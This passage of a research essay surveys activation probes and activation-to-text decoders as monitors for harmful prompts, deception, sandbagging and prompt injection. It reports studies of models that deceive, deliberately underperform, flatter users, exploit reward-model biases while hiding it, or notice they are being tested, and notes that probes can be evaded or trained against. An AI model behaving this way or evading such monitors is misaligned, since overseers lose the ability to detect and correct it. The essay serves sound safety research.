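Oldfield and colleagues chose polynomials to save computation. They train the linear part first, freeze it, and then add higher-degree terms one degree at a time, up to the fifth. The monitor can stop once its score is clearly high or low, and compute the higher terms only for difficult prompts. Stopping early often performed as well as using the full polynomial, with slightly more weights per prompt than a linear probe. The squared terms also show how much each pair of neurons contributed to the score, although these contributions are hard for people to interpret.

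The probes were tested on harmful prompts, many of them adversarial. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts a probe catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Model | Linear | MLP | Polynomial | Polynomial's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
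| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

On Qwen, the polynomial led by 1.85 points on prompts held out from the training set, but by almost nothing on the separate test set. On Gemma and gpt-oss, the lead was larger on the test set, so gains from nonlinearity don't always shrink on new data.

Nonlinear probes offer even smaller gains in detecting false answers. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear and MLP probes on 12 model-dataset pairs, and their AUROCs never differed by more than 0.01.

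In Dong and colleagues' study of prompt injection, the linear probe did better than the MLPs. The test tasks, attacks and agent instructions were all absent from training, and each probe read one token. Across four layers of Qwen3-8B, the linear probe's AUROC ranged from 0.948 to 0.972 and the MLP's from 0.892 to 0.947. A second kind of MLP averaged 0.897, compared with 0.964 for the linear probe. The MLPs' extra capacity may have led them to overfit to the eight training scenarios. Better tuning might also help them, since all the probes in this comparison used the same training settings.

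### Which signals survive a change of setting

Much of a probe's apparent success can come from text that reveals the behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested monitors for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Some inputs contained a system prompt that called for the behaviour, or written reasoning that mentioned it. Filtering out this text lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. The researchers also trained model organisms that showed the behaviour without describing it. On these, AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered test.

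These results count against the practical view if the monitor's job is to catch behaviour that leaves no trace in the text. If the text that gives the behaviour away will also be present in deployment, the probe may still work, but a classifier that reads only the text might work too. The problem doesn't affect every probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a probe to separate lies from honest denials when nothing in the transcripts distinguished them.

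*The Illusion of Intent* reports a more extreme failure. Probes for malicious intent had an AUROC of 1.0, which fell below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words. This is far below chance, so the remaining text must have pushed the probes toward the wrong answers.

A probe may learn a signal that doesn't transfer even when one that does is available. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained linear probes on deception in role-play and tested them on a model's false report about insider trading, where they reached an AUROC of 0.706. They then restricted the probe to a few of the directions along which the role-play activations varied most. They chose these directions using labelled examples from the new test, but still fitted the probe's weights on role-play alone. The AUROC rose to 0.929, close to that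 of a probe trained on the new test. On sandbagging, the same method raised the AUROC from 0.606 to 0.832.

The directions that the original probe weighted most heavily did not transfer. They seemed to reflect surface features of the role-play scenarios. A language model could recover part of the gain without any labels from the new tests by reading examples for each direction and judging how general the direction was. This method reached 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging. These results fit the objection's claim that probes pick up accidental cues. However, Yoo and Skapars didn't edit any activations, so we don't know whether the probed model relies on the directions that transferred.

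Different kinds of deception may also require different probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, with each pair aimed at a type of deception such as concealment or lying under pressure. A standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten test datasets. Replacing it with the best single probe raised the average by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108.

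The larger figure is an upper bound, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its results on that dataset. But a probe chosen on half of a dataset was also the best of 16 on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial datasets where the researchers knew the type of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

The standard probe also raised false alarms on fiction, and on an honest answer, awkward for the company, from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. The researchers suggest that the probe may have reacted to the model telling the truth when its role called for a lie. They advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception worry them most and to train probes for those.

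Hollinsworth and colleagues cite this variety as a reason to use more expressive probes. One MLP could combine several specialised detectors by raising an alarm whenever any of them fires, which a single weighted sum can't do in general. But this would also combine their false alarms, so 16 detectors that each flagged 1% of honest replies could together flag up to 16%.

The prompt-injection probes are the best evidence that a signal can remain in a model's activations even when the model doesn't act on it. Dong and colleagues had a language model rewrite planted instructions until the agent obeyed them. On these successful attacks, a probe still detected the planted instructions from the agent's activations, with an AUROC of 0.999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.992 for Gemma 4 31B. Both figures come from the best layer, chosen after the test. The rewriting was also meant to fool the agent rather than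 the probe, so an attacker who targeted the probe might evade it more often.

### What an alarm justifies

Suppose a model gives a million responses, of which 1,000 are deceptive. A probe catches 90% of the deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Alarms | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |

The share of alarms that are correct is

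900 / 10,890 ≈ 8.3%

An alarm raises the probability of deception from 0.1% to 8.3%, which is a good reason to look more closely. But 11 of every 12 alarms are false, so an alarm alone doesn't justify concluding that the model deceived anyone. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

These figures also assume that the false-positive rate stays the same in use. In Kramár and colleagues' study, the linear probe that used the highest moving average as its score flagged 1.0% of ordinary short prompts but 13.6% of ordinary long ones. If the deception monitor's false-positive rate rose to 13.6%, about 1 in 150 of its alarms would be correct.

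A second check can screen out many false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first probe. With the same error rates and independent errors, it would confirm 810 of the 900 true alarms and about 100 of the 9,990 false ones, so about 89% of the confirmed alarms would be correct. A check that relied on the same cues would repeat many of the first probe's mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a text-based classifier's scores than two text-based classifiers' scores did with each other. This makes a probe useful even when it is no more accurate than a text-based classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, their probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier. The full system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal, so more than 99% of the probe's alarms led only to another check.

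What the model knows matters more once an alarm proves correct. If the model made a false statement because it was confused, its developers can correct the error. If it knew the statement was false, they also have reason to look for a hidden goal that might affect its other answers. Developers can't distinguish these cases by the monitor's accuracy, so an accurate monitor can help with an audit, which is Cooney and colleagues' weak hope, without supporting confident claims about the model's beliefs, which is their strong hope. Developers also need to be careful about retraining the model with the alarms, because training against a probe can change the activations the probe reads without removing the deception, which makes the probe less reliable.

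## What if the decoder is itself a language model?

The most expressive decoders in use are language models. In activation verbalisation, researchers feed an activation from one model, the target, into a second model, which describes it or answers questions about it in plain English. This is appealing because a language model can answer almost any question, not just the one a probe's labels define. But the decoder was trained on much the same text as the target, so if it names an obscure botanist's birth year, the year may have come from its own weights rather than from the activation.

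### Four ways to turn activations into text

Patchscopes needs no training when the decoder is a copy of the target. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researcher gives the decoder a prompt such as "The name of the city is", overwrites one of the decoder's activations with one from the target, and lets the decoder finish the sentence. If the two models differ, the researcher first fits a map that translates the target's activations into the decoder's.

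LatentQA trains the decoder to answer questions about activations. The training data come from conversations in which an initial instruction reveals something about the activations. In one example, the assistant is going to talk about quantum mechanics, the question is how it engages the user, and the correct answer mentions paradoxes in the subject. The decoder receives the activations from every token position at one layer and learns to produce the correct answer.

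Activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in 2025, use more varied training data. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a forum post by researchers who tested them, lists about a million training examples: about 60,000 questions with answers, 300,000 tasks that involve extracting a system prompt, and 600,000 that involve producing words just before or after a position in a document. After training, the oracle gives a written answer to whatever question the researcher asks.

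Natural language autoencoders need no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the target. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a description z. The second, the reconstructor R, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

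loss = average of |h − R(z)|²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. Both first practise on summaries of text, because a verbaliser without this practice wrote nonsense. The researchers measure success as the share of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of |h − h̄|²

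where h̄ is the average activation. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Their output is a few short paragraphs about each activation. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit", the word Claude went on to use. The description also quoted lines of verse that were not in the prompt. Such inventions are common, and their rate stayed roughly constant during training. Claims about the general theme of a text were more often right than claims about names or quotations.

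### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

Li and colleagues call information privileged if it can be obtained by inspecting the target model's internal states but not by prompting the target. A decoder can give correct answers without any privileged information. Activations often contain enough information to reconstruct the prompt, so the decoder could work out what the prompt was about and then answer from its own knowledge.

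To test this, Li and colleagues used a common benchmark with questions such as which currency a country uses. They compared each method with a baseline in which the same language model read only the text of the prompt and the question, not any activations. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of question.

| Target and decoder | Patchscopes | LatentQA | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
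| Ministral 8B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Even the Patchscopes scores come from a lenient scoring method. Following earlier work, Li and colleagues inserted each activation into every layer of the decoder in turn, and counted a question as correct if any of the outputs contained the answer. When they used one source layer and one insertion layer, Llama's average fell to about 0.10.

They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the prompt from Llama's activations at layer 15, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. Its accuracy averaged 0.64, the same as LatentQA's. Success on this benchmark is therefore no evidence of anything beyond the prompt, though the result doesn't prove that LatentQA works by reconstructing the prompt.

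For a stricter test, they fine-tuned targets on biographies of people who don't exist. Each person had six attributes, such as a country of origin and a favourite food. In one dataset the attributes fitted the person's name, so a decoder could guess them from stereotypes. In another they shuffled the attributes among the people, and in a third they invented both the names and the attributes. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six attributes.

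| What the target had learned | What the decoder had learned | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the names | Nothing about these people | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled attributes | Nothing about these people | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Invented attributes | Nothing about these people | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Invented attributes, larger dataset | The same dataset | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Nothing about these people | The larger invented dataset | 0.37 | 0.27 |

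The last two rows show that the decoders did about as well when the target had never encountered the people as when it had learned about them. When the attributes were shuffled, the decoders' answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the target had learned.

The zeros in the third row are weaker evidence, because a decoder can hardly name an invented food it has never encountered, even if it reads the activation well. The target's knowledge may also have been hard to find. A linear probe averaged only 0.25 on the larger dataset, where each attribute had up to ten possible values. But these decoders did no worse when the target knew nothing, whereas a decoder that reports what the target knows should do worse.

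### An audit of two autoencoders

A better test of privileged information is to detect whether someone's opinion changed a model's answer, because the prompt alone doesn't show this. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood tested publicly released autoencoders for a Qwen model and a Gemma model. Sood asked each model survey questions twice, once normally and once with pressure towards a particular option, such as a person stating a preference or a claim that most people had chosen that option. Sood counted the model as swayed if it switched to the suggested answer.

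The verbaliser described the activation at the end of the prompt that contained the pressure. Sood trained a classifier on the words in these descriptions. It predicted the model's chosen answer with an AUROC of 0.992, but predicted whether the pressure had changed that answer with an AUROC of only 0.601. The table compares this classifier with one given only the model's answer and with a linear probe on the same activations.

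| Pressure | Words in the description | Answer alone | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's stated preference | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.683 |
| A claimed majority | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.859 |

The descriptions therefore added nothing to the answer, although the activations held more information. Sood points out that the probe had an advantage because it was trained for exactly this question, and uses the comparison only to show that the information was in the activations.

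The training objective may explain the omission. If a yes-or-no fact accounts for 0.1% of the variance in the activations, leaving it out lowers the autoencoder's FVE by only about 0.001, even if the fact is important and a linear probe can read it perfectly. Sood tested this explanation by adding to the descriptions a sentence about whether the pressure had worked. A true sentence improved the reconstruction no more than a false one. But this test used a different dataset, on which the original descriptions already predicted sway with an AUROC of 0.829 to 0.920, so the true sentence may have been redundant.

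Another possible explanation comes from the toy example. A swayed answer has to match the suggested option. The descriptions carried information about both the answer and the option, since the word classifier could recover the direction of the pressure with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.99, depending on the dataset. But a classifier that adds up a weight for each word can't compare the two, just as a linear probe can't compare a with b. A person reading the descriptions might do better.

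That comparison alone could account for most of the probe's success. A claimed majority swayed Qwen in 23% of trials. Suppose that Qwen would have chosen the suggested option anyway in another 25%, as we would expect by chance with four options. A reader that detected only whether the answer matched the suggestion would score all the swayed trials above the 52% without a match and tie on the 25%. Its AUROC would be

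(52 + ½·25) / 77 ≈ 0.84

The probe's 0.859 is barely higher. It is therefore weak evidence that Qwen represents having changed its mind.

Sood also tried using a language model to judge the descriptions, which could in principle make the comparison. To check the judge, Sood planted a unique word in every description from a swayed trial. That word alone was enough to identify the swayed trials perfectly, but the judge was right only 43.0% of the time on Qwen's descriptions and 70.5% on Gemma's, so Sood didn't rely on it. Many studies of verbalisers use judges like this, and when a judge finds nothing in a description, the information may still be there.

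### Tests with planted secrets

Defenders of these methods point to tests in which the target has a secret that the text never states. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes a target trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the game Taboo. An oracle could name the word when asked. The paper also reports that oracles matched or beat specialised tools on most of the tasks tested. The Taboo result is better evidence than the currency questions, but a good player can guess the word from the hints, so the test still needs a decoder that reads only the text for comparison.

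Independent tests have been less encouraging. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles for Qwen3 models often gave answers too vague to check, and made up details when pressed. Many apparent successes came from paraphrasing text near the activation, which is what most of the oracles' training rewards. In one of its experiments, on facts that Qwen models censor, the oracle was itself a fine-tuned Qwen model and already knew the facts. It answered more readily without any activations, which suggests that the fine-tuning had weakened its tendency to refuse. The researchers remain optimistic and attribute the problems to the training data. *Building Better Activation Oracles* has since reported modest improvements from training data that an oracle can't master by paraphrasing nearby text.

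Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their autoencoders on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training included documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed biases in the reward models that companies use to score answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to discover why the model behaved oddly. Agents using an autoencoder could do this without seeing the model's training data, which agents using earlier tools could not reliably do. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study.

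The autoencoder's training data didn't mention the study, but both of its halves started as copies of the model under investigation, so their weights already contained information about it. Li and colleagues identified this problem. It may not matter for an audit, because anything in those weights came from the suspect model's training, but it does matter for the claim that the model was thinking about reward models when it added chocolate to a recipe. One result suggests that the activations did contribute. Autoencoders trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models, although they often mentioned specific biases. A more direct test would be to feed activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 to the same verbaliser.

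Editing the description provides another kind of evidence. In the rhyming test, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two reconstructions to Claude's activation. About half the time, Claude ended the couplet to fit the new rhyme. In another test, the prompt asked for an odd number but mentioned a reward for even ones, and Claude gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. Because the edit didn't insert the answer itself, this effect is harder to explain as just promoting a word. But the result depended on fine details of the set-up, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Claude's public interface.

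The researchers also searched the descriptions for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had such signs, and on seven of those Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. A verbaliser might recognise an exam question and infer for itself that this is a test. To check that the descriptions follow the activations, the researchers added a direction associated with being tested to Claude's activations. On all six evaluations they tried, this made the signs more common, and subtracting the direction made them rarer.

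Developers are already building on these methods. The *Research* page of Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, lists an August 2026 report on scaling activation oracles to models with a trillion parameters. Larger oracles may read activations better, but they also contain more knowledge, so scale alone won't reveal where their answers come from. Anthropic uses tools that translate activations into text as the basis for monitors in production. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that such tools are becoming more urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. But the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

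### Controls for a decoder with its own knowledge

Some of the controls for small probes still work with language models, but others need replacing.

| Control for a small probe | Version for a language model |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the text | Give the decoder itself the text, with the same fine-tuning |
| Hold out some people or topics from the probe's training | Use facts that were also absent from the decoder's pretraining |
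| Randomise the labels | Use targets that have learned contradictory facts |
| Probe an untrained network | Use a trained target that lacks the fact |
| Edit the activation | Do the same, and check whether the answer changes to match |

Random labels don't help much here because a large model can easily memorise them, and Patchscopes and autoencoders have no labels to randomise. An untrained target model is also a poor control because its activations would look nothing like those the decoder can read, so the decoder's failure on them would be uninformative.

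The text-only baseline has a limitation too. Let x be the prompt, h the activation and Y the property of interest. For a perfect reasoner who already has the prompt, the activation adds

I(h;Y|x) = H(Y|x) − H(Y|x,h)

For the factors of 8,633, this is zero even if the target has worked them out. So a decoder that beats the text-only baseline is probably using something from the target, but one that only matches the baseline may still be reading the target's own conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would do well on the tests they used to track their autoencoders' training.

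Training target models on contradictory facts avoids this difficulty. Suppose one copy of a model learns that a fictional Alice comes from Peru, and another copy learns that she comes from Norway. Both process the same prompt, "Alice comes from", and the decoder isn't told which copy it is reading. Only the activation can then indicate which country the target learned. If the decoder's answers match what the target learned across many such people, neither the prompt nor the decoder's own knowledge can explain the match. Li and colleagues suggest a similar test, in which the target and the decoder would give different answers to the same input.

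These facts are still not privileged in the strict sense, because each copy would name Alice's country if asked. To show that a decoder finds knowledge the target conceals, researchers also need to compare the decoder's answers with what a good reader could infer from the target's output.

Restricting what passes between the two models also limits the decoder's contribution. *Predictive Concept Decoders* compresses the activation into a short list of concepts, and a second model answers questions using only that list. A person can see which concepts the answer relied on, though the second model can still draw its own conclusions from them. Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trains a decoder to write example texts instead of explanations. Anyone can check an example by running the target on it and measuring how closely the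 new activation aligns with the original direction. Readers therefore don't have to trust the decoder's description, but someone still has to work out what the examples have in common.

None of these controls fully rules out the problem from the toy example, in which the decoder combines facts that the target has not combined. If the target has learned only that Alice comes from Lima, a decoder that has learned where Lima is can still answer "Peru". Researchers could test for this with an invented town. They would teach one target that Alice comes from Quorvale and, in separate documents, that Quorvale is in Peru. They would teach a second target only that Alice comes from Quorvale, and teach the decoder neither fact. If the decoder answers "Peru" for the first target but not for the second, and the same holds for many other people and towns, the link between town and country must have come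 from the target.
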